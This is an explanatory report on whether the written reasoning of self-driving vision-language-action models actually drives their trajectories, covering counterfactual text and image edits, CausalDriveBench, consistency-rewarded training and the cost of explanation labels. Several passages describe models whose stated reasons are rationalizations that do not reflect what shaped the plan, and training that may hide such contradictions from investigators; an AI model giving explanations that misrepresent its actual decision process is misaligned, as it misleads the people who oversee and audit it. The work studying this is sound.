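Researchers met the same problem earlier in language models, which often write out their reasoning before they answer a question. Some altered the written steps, and *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which the answer often stayed the same. Others altered a cue in the question, such as a hint at the answer, and checked whether the written reasoning reflected the change. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) places *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) in this second group.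 Manalu, Wazir and colleagues also relay a warning that a model's failure to mention an influential factor does not settle whether its reasoning is faithful. Anyone testing a driving model must also decide how much movement counts as a change, because a trajectory can move by a few centimetres, whereas an answer to a question either changes or doesn't.

### Training with and without written reasons

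In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) studied the question through training. They had GPT-4.1 write the reasoning for about 50,000 scenes from the nuPlan recordings. GPT-4.1 received the correct list of objects and the human driver's later path, so it was justifying a known outcome. People reviewed about 5,000 of the texts and sent back only two.

The researchers then trained versions of one vision-language model with different information removed. In the table, "movement" means the car's current speed and recent path, and "route" means its navigation goal. The score is out of 100 and comes from a simulator that carries out the plan for three seconds.

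| Information the model received or wrote | Score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Images, movement, route and written reasoning | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Images, movement and route | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| Movement and route only | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Images, route, current speed and written reasoning | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| Images and written reasoning only | 79.19 | 6.58% |

Removing the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the images, had almost no effect. Removing the movement and route data lowered the score by 13 points. Song and colleagues found the same pattern with a second language model and with OmniDrive. They propose that training produces reasoning as a by-product and that the plan comes mainly from the movement and route data, which they call the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis.

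The test also has a weakness, since a model can score 92.54 without images of the road. Over three seconds, most cars keep doing what they were already doing, so a network can predict their path from their recent movement. If images don't raise the score, reasoning about them is unlikely to raise it either. The result therefore can't show how the model would use its text when the car's recent movement is a poor guide, such as when a pedestrian steps out.

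Comparing separately trained models is also limited because a model trained without reasons may find a different way to the same trajectory. Manalu and colleagues make this objection. They also say that Song and colleagues never edited the reasoning of a fixed model, but Song and colleagues' paper includes such a test, which they may have added in a later version. When they replaced the driving decision in the text with an incompatible one from another scene, the score fell from 92.38 to 92.17. The score measures driving quality, not how far the trajectory moved, but a planner that followed the wrong decisions should have driven much worse.

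The researchers also fed the model slightly false movement data to find out how much it relied on them. They added a sideways speed equal to a fraction *δ* of the car's speed and calculated

reliance = mean of [shift of the endpoint / (*δ* × *v* × *T*)]

where *v* is the car's speed and *T* the length of the plan in seconds. At 10 metres per second with *δ* = 0.1, the false sideways speed is 1 metre per second. A planner that believed it completely would end three metres to the side after three seconds and get a reliance of 1. The average for the tested model was 2.17, so it overreacted to the false number even though the images contradicted it. When the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent path, the plan turned the other way while the text still described the correct manoeuvre. They found this contradiction in every sample they inspected.

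This is the paper's best evidence, because it identifies something that influenced the car's trajectory but that the text didn't mention. The attention figures are weaker evidence. While the model generated the trajectory, its last layer gave 27% of its attention to the movement and route data, 19% to the written reasoning and under 2% to the images. The 19% is too high to support Song and colleagues' reading of an almost complete disconnect, and attention weights don't measure influence anyway, as Kim and Canny's causal filter showed.

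Reinforcement learning did not restore the link between the model's text and its plan. But the rewards covered position, speed and format, not whether the plan agreed with the text. NVIDIA rewarded that agreement when training Alpamayo-R1.

### Editing a model's own words

Manalu and colleagues tested four VLAs as their developers had released them: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. The Alpamayo-R1 in this study is the released version that had only supervised training. For each scene, the researchers let the model write its trace, changed the text in one of five ways and generated the trajectory again with the same images and random numbers. For the taxi's trace, the edits might look like this:

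| Edit | Text that the planner receives |
|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing |
| Filler | Full stops and line breaks, as long as the original |
| Mistake | A language model's rewrite with the wrong decision: "Speed up past the pedestrian" |
| Negate | A fixed template: "The crossing is clear, so there is no need to stop" |
| Swap | A decision from another scene: "Accelerate to keep up with the car in front" |

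A network may react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. The researchers therefore also tried a paraphrase of each trace and subtracted its effect:

effect of edit = *D*(edited, original) − *D*(paraphrased, original)

*D* is the average displacement error between two trajectories from the same model, so here it measures movement, not driving mistakes. Suppose "Speed up past the pedestrian" moves the taxi's trajectory by 0.7 metres and "Halt for the person on the crossing" moves it by 0.2. The difference, 0.5 metres, is the effect of the changed meaning. For scale, the researchers also blanked the cameras. If that moves the trajectory by 3 metres, changing the meaning has about 17% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

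The average effects, in metres, were:

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
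| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Deleting the reasoning text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than replacing it with wrong text did. For ORION, a rewrite that gave the wrong decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Both models seem to depend on having something where the reasoning goes, and much less on what it means. An investigator who deleted AutoVLA's trace and saw the trajectory move might wrongly conclude that the stated reason had been important.

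Alpamayo-1.5 behaved in nearly the opposite way. All three edits that changed the meaning of the trace moved its trajectory, the strongest by 19.46% of the camera effect. But deleting the trace moved the trajectory only half a centimetre more than paraphrasing it did. Most likely, the planner can already get the information in a true sentence from the images, so it normally doesn't need the text, but a false sentence adds something new and can change the plan.

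According to Manalu and colleagues, the two Alpamayo models differ only in Alpamayo-1.5's extra reinforcement learning, which may have made its planner rely more on the stated reasons. But comparing one pair of models can't show which reward was responsible.

The 19.46% is not the text's share of the decision. Blanking the cameras removes the road, the lanes and every other vehicle, so the trajectory would shift a long way even if the planner obeyed its text perfectly. Changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" might call for a shift of only a metre or two. The average displacement also has no direction, so a trajectory that moved away from the edited instruction counts as much as one that followed it.

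A weak response to false text may be good driving. If the text were "the crossing is clear" while the cameras showed a pedestrian on it, a planner that acted on the text would be dangerous.

### When the text and the trajectory disagree

The researchers also checked whether unedited traces matched the driving. For scenes in which a model's trace specified going left or right, they compared that direction with the side the trajectory ended on. AutoVLA's trajectory ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes from DriveLM. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both close to the rate expected by chance.

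The measure works for turns at junctions but not for small adjustments. If Manalu and colleagues measured the endpoint from the car's initial heading, as their description suggests, a bend in the road can hide a small adjustment. On a left-hand bend with a radius of 300 metres, a car that travels 60 metres ends up about 60² / (2 × 300) = 6 metres to the left. If it also moves a metre to the right to clear a parked truck, it still ends up 5 metres to the left, and the test records a contradiction. The test would also miss the move if the car passed the truck and returned to the middle of its lane before the plan ended.

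Many Alpamayo traces seem to describe nudges of this kind. For AutoVLA, the median endpoints of trajectories described as "left" and "right" were 7.06 metres apart, which suggests that most of them were turns. For Alpamayo-1.5, they were 0.01 metres apart. This small gap could come from a real disconnect between the traces and the trajectories, from the way it was measured, or both. A fairer test would measure the distance from the centre of the lane. Ideally, it would compare "nudge left" with "nudge right" in the same scene, so that any bend in the road affected both trajectories equally.

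AutoVLA's trajectories nearly always matched its stated decisions, but on the same dataset, rewriting the text to state the wrong decision moved them by only 8% of the camera effect. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could shape both the text and the trajectory. A regulator who checked only whether the two matched would rate AutoVLA highly but learn little about whether the trajectory depended on the text.

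For the image tests, Manalu and colleagues found the object that each trace named, such as a stopped truck, and erased it from every camera view. They compared three editing programs and chose the one that five human raters scored 4.61 out of 5 on average, partly because it also removed shadows and reflections. Reviewers then discarded scenes where the object was still recognizable, which left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

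The new traces never mentioned the erased object as if it were still there, which suggests that these models describe what is in the images and don't just repeat common reasons. But the trajectory did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's trace changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while the trajectory stayed nearly the same. The researchers inspected all the cases but don't report how often the trace and trajectory disagreed. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment on Alpamayo-R1 that found the reverse, in which small changes to the images altered the driving, sometimes enough to cause a collision, but left the written reason unchanged.

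### A benchmark of causes

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, ask whether driving models can tell which objects in a scene matter. Their benchmark sorts visible objects into three classes. An object *X* is active if

state of the car with *X* present ≠ state of the car with *X* absent

where the state is the car's speed, acceleration and change of heading, and *X* is absent for the whole of the preceding two seconds. An object is dormant if it has no such effect now but could acquire one within half a second through a single realistic movement of its own. Anything else is a distractor. At a junction, the green light may be active, a pedestrian walking towards the kerb dormant and a parked car a distractor.

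The pedestrian in the taxi case is standing still and looking at a phone. The benchmark's rules exclude stationary people who show no sign of moving into the road, so this pedestrian would be a distractor unless the taxi actually braked for them.

The researchers built the benchmark from 850 scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 examined the images, map and movements and drew up a graph of which objects affected the car and each other.
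2. Human reviewers checked all 3,189 usable graphs and corrected 46% of them. Most corrections changed an object's class, usually by turning a supposed cause into a distractor.
3. A program picked a varied subset, and a language model used it to write 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red.
4. Language models and geometric checks produced 1,177 trajectories for altered scenes. An audit removed 177 that hit something or left the permitted road.

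In a separate check of 365 questions, a reviewer who could not see the official answers disagreed with three of them, an error rate of 0.82%. Agreement between annotators was clearly lower for dormant objects than for the other classes. These were careful checks of whether people agree, but they cannot establish why the recorded drivers acted as they did, because nobody can rerun a past drive without a particular car to see what the driver would do.

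Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general-purpose ones. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, did best, with 70.6% correct. Guessing would have produced 45.8%, and Alpamayo-1.5 got 36.9%. Some of the low scores probably reflect trouble with the format, because the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong. ORION got 0% on several types of multiple-choice question, whereas a model that only misunderstood traffic would probably have got some right by chance.

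Across the 13 models, the correlation between correct answers and trajectory error was −0.1. The researchers conclude that language and driving are statistically decoupled. Thirteen models are weak evidence for this, since by the usual approximation the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The correlation also compares different models. One may have a better trajectory planner and another a better language model, which would hide any link between text and driving within each model.

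The altered scenes test individual models more directly. The researchers described a change to the scene in words, such as a light turning red, and asked the model for a new trajectory. ORION's trajectory stayed essentially the same 98.7% of the time, and Alpamayo-1.5's 34%. WiseAD did best, changing its trajectory meaningfully in the right direction in 48.7% of cases. However, the cameras still showed the original scene, so a model could fail because it relied on the camera images over the prompt.

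Chembu and colleagues report the finding closest to Manalu and colleagues' work, though it comes from a single scene. They replaced the reasoning of several models with texts that called for incompatible manoeuvres, and Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory did not change, whichever inputs they hid. By contrast, Manalu and colleagues found that such edits moved the same model's trajectory by about half a metre on average.

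Both results can be right. If an edit moved the trajectory by 3.2 metres in a fifth of scenes and not at all in the rest, the average would be 0.64 metres, and a scene picked at random would most likely show no change. The recordings may also explain some of the difference, since Manalu and colleagues used data in the format Alpamayo was built for and CausalDriveBench uses another dataset. Manalu and colleagues' average over 349 events is much better evidence about the model in general, since the single scene proves only that editing the text can leave the trajectory unchanged. An investigator therefore has to run the test on the crash in question, because a model's average doesn't show whether the text affected the trajectory in that crash.

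### What a low effect proves

If changing the words does not change the trajectory, the words did not affect how the car drove in that scene. The stated reason could still be true, because the text and the trajectory may share a cause. The same pedestrian in the same images could lead the model to write "Stop for the pedestrian" and, separately, lead the planner to stop.

Only the two tests together can separate these cases:

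| After editing the words | After erasing the pedestrian | What the investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi still stops | Taxi drives on | The pedestrian mattered, and the sentence was right, though it didn't cause the stop |
| Taxi drives on | Taxi drives on | The pedestrian mattered, and the sentence may have helped to cause the stop |
| Taxi still stops | Taxi still stops | Something else was enough to stop the taxi |
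| Taxi drives on | Taxi still stops | The words can sway the planner, but the pedestrian wasn't needed for the stop |

Even the third row doesn't prove that the pedestrian had no influence. As with the two arsonists, the investigator would also have to erase the pedestrian and any other possible cause together.

Researchers disagree about how much a faithful explanation requires. Manalu and colleagues expect the trajectory to depend on the text. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness doesn't require this, so a sentence can be faithful without affecting the trajectory. The weaker requirement is usually enough for accountability, since the injured passenger wants to know whether the taxi braked for the pedestrian, and it matters little whether the text played a part in the decision. But if a VLA's text has little effect on the trajectory, the main reason for trusting it more than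 an onlooker's account is gone, and its position before the trajectory in the log is not evidence that it is true.

### Rewarding consistent reasons

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tried to train a model to write more faithful reasoning traces. They first had an annotator compare 200 responses from Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectories often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

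Their own model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre before it produces the trajectory. A smaller model called Pinocchio, the critic, makes five checks on each attempt:

- whether the description matches the images
- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the manoeuvre follows from the justification
- whether the trajectory carries out the manoeuvre
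- whether the trajectory also fits the justification

The reward combines trajectory error with the critic's verdicts, along with a term for correct formatting:

reward = −(trajectory error) + Σ log *c*

where *c* is the probability that the critic gives to each pair being consistent. If it gives 0.9 to four pairs and 0.1 to the fifth, the sum is −2.72, and −2.30 of that comes from the doubtful pair. One broken link therefore costs far more than four good ones.

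The results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on American ones, were:

| Training | Trajectory error | Traces that passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Rewarded for trajectory error | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Rewarded for matching an expert's reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Rewarded by Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

The critic made the traces more consistent but the trajectories slightly less accurate. Its advantage over the expert comparison was under four points, and the scoring may have favoured it, because Pinocchio learned from labels produced by Google's Gemini model, which also scored the final results. Gemini had agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of the pairs, so its scores aren't arbitrary, but a planner can still learn its particular scoring tendencies.

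Foutter and colleagues also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model responded properly in both text and trajectory in five scenes (7.6%), and Alpamayo-1.5 did so in three (4.6%). The researchers present this as a 1.6-fold improvement.

They concede that a faithful trace must pass all five checks, but that a trace that passes may still be a rationalization, because the planner can bypass the text. None of the checks tests for this by editing a trace and rerunning the planner. Training of this kind could make an investigator's work harder by removing the visible contradictions that would have exposed a rationalization.

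### Letting stated facts veto a path

Jain and colleagues chose a design in which the text can affect the driving in only one way, and that way leaves a record. They took an existing planner, Drive-JEPA, and left it unchanged:

1. The planner proposes 32 candidate paths and scores them.
2. A separate vision-language model writes a fact sheet with items such as the traffic light, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the free distance before the car must stop.
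3. A program removes any path that breaks one of five rules, for example by going more than 3 metres beyond the stated free distance.
4. The planner takes its highest-scoring path from those that remain. If none remains, its original choice stands.

Whenever the check changes the path, the log can record which rule and which fact caused the change. Overrides of an opaque planner by Mobileye's RSS formula can be explained in the same way, but the facts used in this check come from a neural network and may be wrong. The check changed the path in 1,221 frames of a difficult simulator test, and the simulator confirmed the stated fact in only 40% of them. On real images, the network missed about a third of red lights.

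The fact check raised the planner's score from 41.2 to 43.6 out of 100. To test whether the facts caused the gain, Jain and colleagues switched to the planner's next-best path in the same frames without consulting any facts. The fact check scored 2.0 points higher than this control, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 4.2, so the gain may have come largely from simply changing the path. With perfectly accurate facts taken from the map, the margin was 3.6 points and the interval was entirely above zero. Better facts could therefore help, although improving the model that writes them did not increase the gain.

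The researchers also fed the same facts into two learned components. One changed its choice in more than a third of frames when the facts were missing, so it was evidently using them. But the facts didn't improve the driving of either component, and neither recorded which fact had affected its choice. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that both designs were weak, so the comparison doesn't show that learned components can't use facts well.

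A wrong reason in such a log is more useful for accountability than a plausible trace. If the fact sheet gave a free distance of 12 metres on an empty road, an investigator could quickly find the error by comparing the figure with the video. However, the log gives no information when the planner brakes on its own or the fact sheet leaves out a danger.

### The taxi's stop under test

Suppose the taxi ran a model like Alpamayo-1.5, which responded to a dark patch of road as if it were a stopped car. Its trace was "Stop for the pedestrian stepping onto the crossing".

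The trace is fair evidence that the model registered the pedestrian, because Manalu and colleagues found that such traces stopped mentioning objects once the objects were gone. It is weak evidence that the pedestrian was about to step out, and it gives no information about the dark patch.

The log contains no rejected alternatives. The investigator could change the text to "Slow gently for the pedestrian" and generate new trajectories, or rerun the original scene with a different random seed. Either test would show which plans the model could produce, but not that it had compared them with hard braking.

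To find the factor that made the difference, the investigator would edit the words in the trace, erase the pedestrian and paint over the patch in separate runs, using the same random numbers each time. If the taxi drove on only when the patch was painted over, the trace gave the wrong cause. The investigator would also need to test the taxi's recorded speed and recent path separately, because Song and colleagues' models relied on them heavily. These tests require a working copy of the model and the complete inputs, both of which belong to the company.

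Traffic law again determines whether the stop was permitted. The tests bear on responsibility, though, because a company can run them before it puts a taxi on the road. If deleting the trace hardly changed the trajectory in those tests, the company would have known that the sentence on the passenger's screen did not cause the taxi to stop.

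## What explanation data costs to collect

Displaying an explanation on a passenger's screen costs almost nothing, but the model that writes it has to learn from driving scenes that people or other models have labeled with explanations. Researchers describe this labeling in detail, but the accounts discussed here don't include wages, hours or prices, so every dollar figure below is an estimate from stated assumptions.

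### From dashcam video to written reason

BDD-X began as dashcam recordings of people driving, mostly in cities. Kim and colleagues recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They chose workers who knew US driving rules and had passed a qualification test, and asked them to imagine they were driving instructors.

Each video lasted about 40 seconds, and workers could pause it or move backwards and forwards. For every action, they marked when it started and ended, then wrote what the driver did in one box and why in another. One worker wrote that the car was moving into the left lane, and gave as the reason that the school bus in front was stopping. The researchers used two boxes because early trials showed that this helped workers understand the task. They also inspected some of the results by hand.

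The finished dataset has 6,984 videos, or about 77 hours of driving, with more than 26,000 annotated actions, between three and four per video on average.

Workers could watch the whole video, so they could use later events to explain earlier ones. If a car slowed and a pedestrian stepped out two seconds later, a worker might give the pedestrian as the reason even if the driver had slowed for something else.

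### What agreement between annotators shows

Two different workers labelled each of 998 training videos. Kim and colleagues measured how closely the workers' marked times agreed by dividing the time both marked by the time at least one marked. If one marks seconds 10 to 18 and the other marks 12 to 20, they share six seconds out of ten, an overlap of 0.6. The average overlap was 0.63.

The workers also disagreed about how many actions there were. In 28% of the videos, one worker marked at least three more actions than the other, even though the average video has fewer than four actions.

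Where the marked times overlapped by more than half, the researchers compared the wording using CIDEr, a similarity score that can go well above 100. The workers' reasons scored 97.49, against 28.39 for reasons paired at random, and their descriptions of what the car did scored 142.60. The workers therefore agreed far more than chance would predict, but less about why the car did something than about what it did. Random pairing is an easy standard to beat, because a reason for stopping seldom resembles a reason for turning. In a stricter comparison, against reasons from other clips with the same action, the workers' reasons scored only about one and a half times as high.

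An agreement score may be low only because workers worded the same reason differently, or because they gave different reasons that are both acceptable. When a car stops second in a queue at a red light, for example, one worker may mention the light and another the car ahead. Even perfect agreement would not prove that the workers had identified the driver's actual reason.

### Separating causes from what happened next

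Under the labelling guidelines for NVIDIA's Chain of Causation dataset, described in *Alpamayo-R1*, annotators should prefer the immediate cause. In the queue example, the label for the second car should therefore mention the stopped car ahead and not the red light. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also makes the "correct" reason partly a convention. If a model trained on these labels leaves out the red light, an investigator can't conclude that it failed to detect the light.

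The human labelling works as follows:

1. A program selects clips in which the car makes a clear decision, such as yielding to a pedestrian.
2. The annotation focuses on a keyframe, usually half a second before the car's behaviour starts to change.
3. The annotator examines the two seconds before the keyframe and lists whatever might affect the decision, such as the colour of a light or the position of a cyclist.
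4. The annotator then uses the next six seconds to identify what the car did, choosing at most one decision about speed and one about steering from fixed lists.
5. The annotator writes a reason that uses only the causes listed in step 3, along with the route or traffic rules where they apply.

The labelling tool clearly separates the earlier footage from the later footage to keep later events out of the causes, but NVIDIA does not say in its description that the tool hides the later part. An annotator who has already seen a pedestrian step out may find it hard to ignore that while listing causes.

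A second annotator checks every label. Experienced auditors then recheck 10% to 20% of the labels, selected according to the annotators' performance. Among other things, they require the reason to logically explain the decision, so they send circular reasons back for rework.

Annotators also discard clips that show illegal or unsafe driving. This makes sense for training a car to drive, but it leaves the model without examples of how to explain a bad decision.

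The dataset contains 700,000 video segments. NVIDIA says people verified roughly 10% of them, or about 70,000, and it used models such as GPT-5 to label at scale. The number of reasoning traces grew to 3 million for Alpamayo 1.5. NVIDIA's model card lists human, model-written and rule-based labels but not the share of each, so a buyer can't tell how many of the 3 million a person checked.

### How the datasets compare

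*DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) breaks each scene into linked questions about what is there, what it will do and how the car should respond. It has two versions, one with real video and one made in a simulator. For the real video, five experts designed the question templates, and people with driving experience answered most of the questions.

The Traffic Anomaly Reasoning (TAR) benchmark provides a fully machine-labelled set based on footage from fixed roadside cameras. In *Reason or Recite*, Kulkarni (2026) audited the benchmark's training labels before building a system that won its main competition.

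| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the labels | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-X | 26,000 actions in 6,984 videos | Crowd workers | Qualification test and some manual inspection |
| BDD-OIA | 35,000 annotations on 22,900 clips | Annotators choosing from fixed lists | No details in Marcu and colleagues' comparison |
| DriveLM, real video | About 443,000 questions and answers on 4,871 frames | Mostly people with driving experience, with a program for factual questions | Inspectors sampled 10% of each batch |
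| LingoQA | 419,900 questions and answers on 28,000 clips | People wrote notes, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 expanded | Two answers per test question, then manual review |
| Chain of Causation | 700,000 segments | People and models such as GPT-5 | Second annotator and audits for human labels |
| TAR training set | 44,040 annotations on 3,670 videos | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma-4 | Kulkarni's later audit |

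None of the sources for this table gives an hourly wage, total hours or a price per label. Sima and colleagues refer only to "reasonable costs". *Where Does the Answer Come From?* (2026), which presents a benchmark built on driving images, comes closest. It reports that graduate students were paid by the hour at rates similar to those for research assistants, but doesn't give the rate.

The sizes are also hard to compare because a label can take seconds or several minutes to produce. DriveLM counts a "yes" about whether an object will be in the car's path as one answer, while a Chain of Causation label requires someone to study eight seconds of video and write a reason. A longer answer isn't always more informative. One DriveLM answer gives "there is no safety issue" as the reason a vehicle will keep its speed, which could apply to almost any uneventful scene.

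LingoQA shows that a small amount of human work can produce a large dataset. Vehicle operators wrote short notes about events during their drives, such as a pedestrian on a crossing and the need to stop, and GPT-3.5 turned the notes into questions and answers. For another part of the dataset, annotators described three 30-minute drives second by second, and GPT-4 generated about 152,500 question-answer pairs from their captions. More than a third of LingoQA comes from those 90 minutes of driving. This method saves a lot of human time, but one wrong caption can affect dozens of answers.

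### A formula for the cost

The cost of a set of explanation labels is roughly

total cost = *F* + (*N* × *k* × *t* × *w*) + *R* + (*M* × *p*)

- *F* is the fixed cost of writing guidelines, building the labelling tool and training annotators.
- *N* is the number of clips or actions that people label.
- *k* is the number of annotators who label each one.
- *t* is the time each label takes, in hours.
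- *w* is the hourly wage.
- *R* is the cost of reviewing and correcting labels.
- *M* is the number of machine-written labels and *p* is the price of each.

Suppose a company wants 26,000 written reasons, about as many as BDD-X has. If each takes three minutes and annotators earn $15 an hour, one annotator per action costs

26,000 × 1 × 0.05 × $15 = $19,500

With three annotators per action, the cost is $58,500. Both figures exclude review and fixed costs, and neither is an estimate of what Kim and colleagues paid.

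Reviewing labels can cost almost three-quarters as much as writing them. If the company copies NVIDIA's procedure and has a second annotator spend one minute on each label at the same wage, review adds $6,500. If auditors on $40 an hour then spend three minutes on each of 15% of the labels, they add another $7,800. The total with one annotator writing each label rises from $19,500 to $33,800.

Relabelling rejected work raises the cost further. DriveLM's inspectors sent back a whole batch if the sample they checked wasn't good enough. If one batch in five fails, and relabelled batches fail at the same rate, annotators would label each batch an average of 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times, raising the original $19,500 to about $24,400.

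The fixed cost is the hardest to estimate. *Temporal Object Captioning for Street Scene Videos from LiDAR Tracks* (2025) notes that manual annotation needs an extensive labelling scheme and still varies between annotators. A company that rushes the guidelines may save money on *F* but spend the savings on *R*.

### Rare events, new countries and changed models

Ordinary driving includes many red lights but few unusual hazards. Suppose the company wants 500 examples of a rare reason for braking, and one in 200 hard-braking clips shows it. Someone then has to watch 100,000 clips to find them. At 20 seconds per clip and $15 an hour, the search costs about $8,300, while labelling the 500 examples costs $375. A program can narrow the search if the event leaves a recognizable pattern in the car's data.

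Recordings of human driving won't contain cases like the taxi's phantom obstacle, because human drivers don't brake for errors in perception software. The company would need recordings of its own vehicles making that mistake. It would also need logs or tests that show what caused each stop, because an annotator who saw only the video would probably attribute the stop to the pedestrian.

Expanding to another country adds costs because traffic rules differ. A worker who knows American roads expects a car turning left to wait for oncoming traffic, but in Britain the car turning right has to wait. BDD-X relied on workers who knew US rules, while LingoQA's clips, according to *V3LMA* (2025), come from central London. At the earlier rates, writing 5,000 new labels for each country would cost only $3,750, but adapting the guidelines and training local annotators could easily cost more.

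Translation adds to the cost. DriveLM's annotators worked in Chinese, so the researchers translated common terms with a word list, used GPT-3.5 for the rest and checked its translations by hand. The Chain of Causation labels for Alpamayo 1.5 are in English, so a company that wants to show reasons to passengers in Munich would also need German labels and someone to check that they give the same cause.

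When the driving model is updated, reasons written for human driving stay usable because they never described the model. But if the company had tested why its own model braked in 5,000 scenes, it would have to repeat those tests after every significant update. Changing the list of permitted reasons also costs money. If the company adds "phantom obstacle" to the list, someone must check whether old labels need to change. At 30 seconds each, rechecking 26,000 labels would take 217 hours and cost $3,250.

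### What machine labelling saves

Labels are cheapest in a simulator, where a program already has the position of every object. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a training set with 28 million question-answer pairs generated this way. Paying people 75 cents per pair to write them would cost $21 million. All of the scenes come from one simulated town, though, and the labels follow templates. GPT-4 produced up to 20 rewordings of each pair to keep models from memorizing particular phrases, but this added no new situations.

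Another advantage of the simulator version of DriveLM is that its labels can be faithful to the planner that drives the car, as in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*. The planner is rule-based, and a program records which of its rules were active. The labels may not be faithful to a network trained on them.

Generating explanations automatically from real video requires a model that can interpret the scene. For Chain of Causation, a program looks for moments when the car's movement changes, such as when it starts to brake. A model then takes the video and the car's path and speed, and writes the decision, its causes and a short reason. NVIDIA says that hand labelling is "expensive and slow" and that its newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, can shorten the work from months to days. NVIDIA sells the hardware that such models run on, and gives no price for either method.

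To see how much money this might save, assume that a detailed label takes a person ten minutes at $25 an hour and that a machine-written one costs 3 cents. For a dataset the size of Chain of Causation, the costs would be:

| How the company produces 700,000 labels | Labelling cost |
|---|---|
| People write all of them | $2.9 million |
| People write 70,000 and nobody checks the machine's 630,000 | $311,000 |
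| People write 70,000 and check all of the machine's labels | $1.8 million |

The last row assumes that each check takes two minutes and that 46% of the machine labels, the same share as in CausalDriveBench, need another eight minutes of correction. The cost of a checked machine label is then

*p* + *w* × (checking time + error rate × correction time)

which gives 3 cents + $25 × (2 + 0.46 × 8) / 60, or about $2.40. That is still cheaper than the $4.17 a person would charge to write one, but most of the saving disappears. Machine labelling is very cheap mainly when nobody checks the results.

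The error rate depends heavily on what reviewers look for. Song and colleagues' reviewers checked readable texts and sent back only two of about 5,000 machine-written reasons. CausalDriveBench's reviewers had to decide whether each object had affected the car, which probably exposed more mistakes. A company could report a low error rate by asking its reviewers an easier question.

### The errors that machines add

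Kulkarni's audit gives the most detailed account of what can go wrong. For the TAR training set, Gemini 3.1 Pro described each video, and Gemma-4 turned the descriptions into questions, answers and reasoning. For 910 videos, the pipeline also used notes that people had written earlier.

Some of the reasoning traces cited those descriptions or notes, instead of the video, to justify an answer. A search for phrases such as "ground truth" and "the provided description" found this in 10.1% of the traces for scene descriptions (about 370) and about 1% of the traces across all tasks. Both figures are lower bounds because the search found only explicit wording. A model trained on these traces learns to cite a source that it will never receive. If a driving model did this after a crash, an investigator might waste time looking for a document that didn't exist.

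Other traces contained a conclusion but no evidence for it. When the correct answer to a yes-or-no question was "no", 46.1% of the traces included no reference to a time in the video, even though ruling out an event requires checking the whole recording.

Mistakes also spread from one label to the next. In one case, the original description included a collision that never happened, and the pipeline based a group of questions on it. Checking the video's twelve annotations for consistency would not necessarily reveal the error. Kulkarni found factual errors like this by inspecting a small sample and does not give their overall rate, although they are more serious than a stray reference to a missing description.

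Kulkarni then had another model rewrite all the reasoning. Outside the scene-description task, the share of traces with no time reference fell from 33.1% to 0.2%. But the rewriting model had to keep every original answer, including the wrong ones, so it could produce detailed, time-stamped evidence for a collision that had not occurred. Kulkarni acknowledges that the improved figures measure the structure of the reasoning, not its accuracy.

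The 10.1% comes from labels for roadside footage, so it isn't an error rate for driving datasets. Driving datasets can have the same underlying problem, because a labelling model often receives information that the driving model won't have. The *Alpamayo-R1* pipeline gives the labelling model the six seconds after the decision and relies on a prompt to stop it from treating later events as causes. For recordings without a later path, NVIDIA's example code for Alpamayo 2 Super has the model predict one and then write a reason as if the car had followed it, so the label explains a manoeuvre that no vehicle carried out.

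Developers also use models to grade the labels. NVIDIA had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples, covering the decision, its causes and the link between them. GPT-5's results matched human judgement 92% of the time. By this measure, the structured labels scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. This is a relative gain, which could mean a rise from 10 to 23 out of 100 or from 30 to 70.

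Using GPT-5 as both labeller and grader carries some risk. In Kulkarni's experiments, a model choosing between two answers picked the one from its own model family on 42.8% of items, although that family's answer was better on only 37.8%. It also tended to pick whichever answer came last. NVIDIA's true-or-false format avoids the ordering problem, and the 92% agreement is reassuring, but people still need to check samples that neither model has selected.

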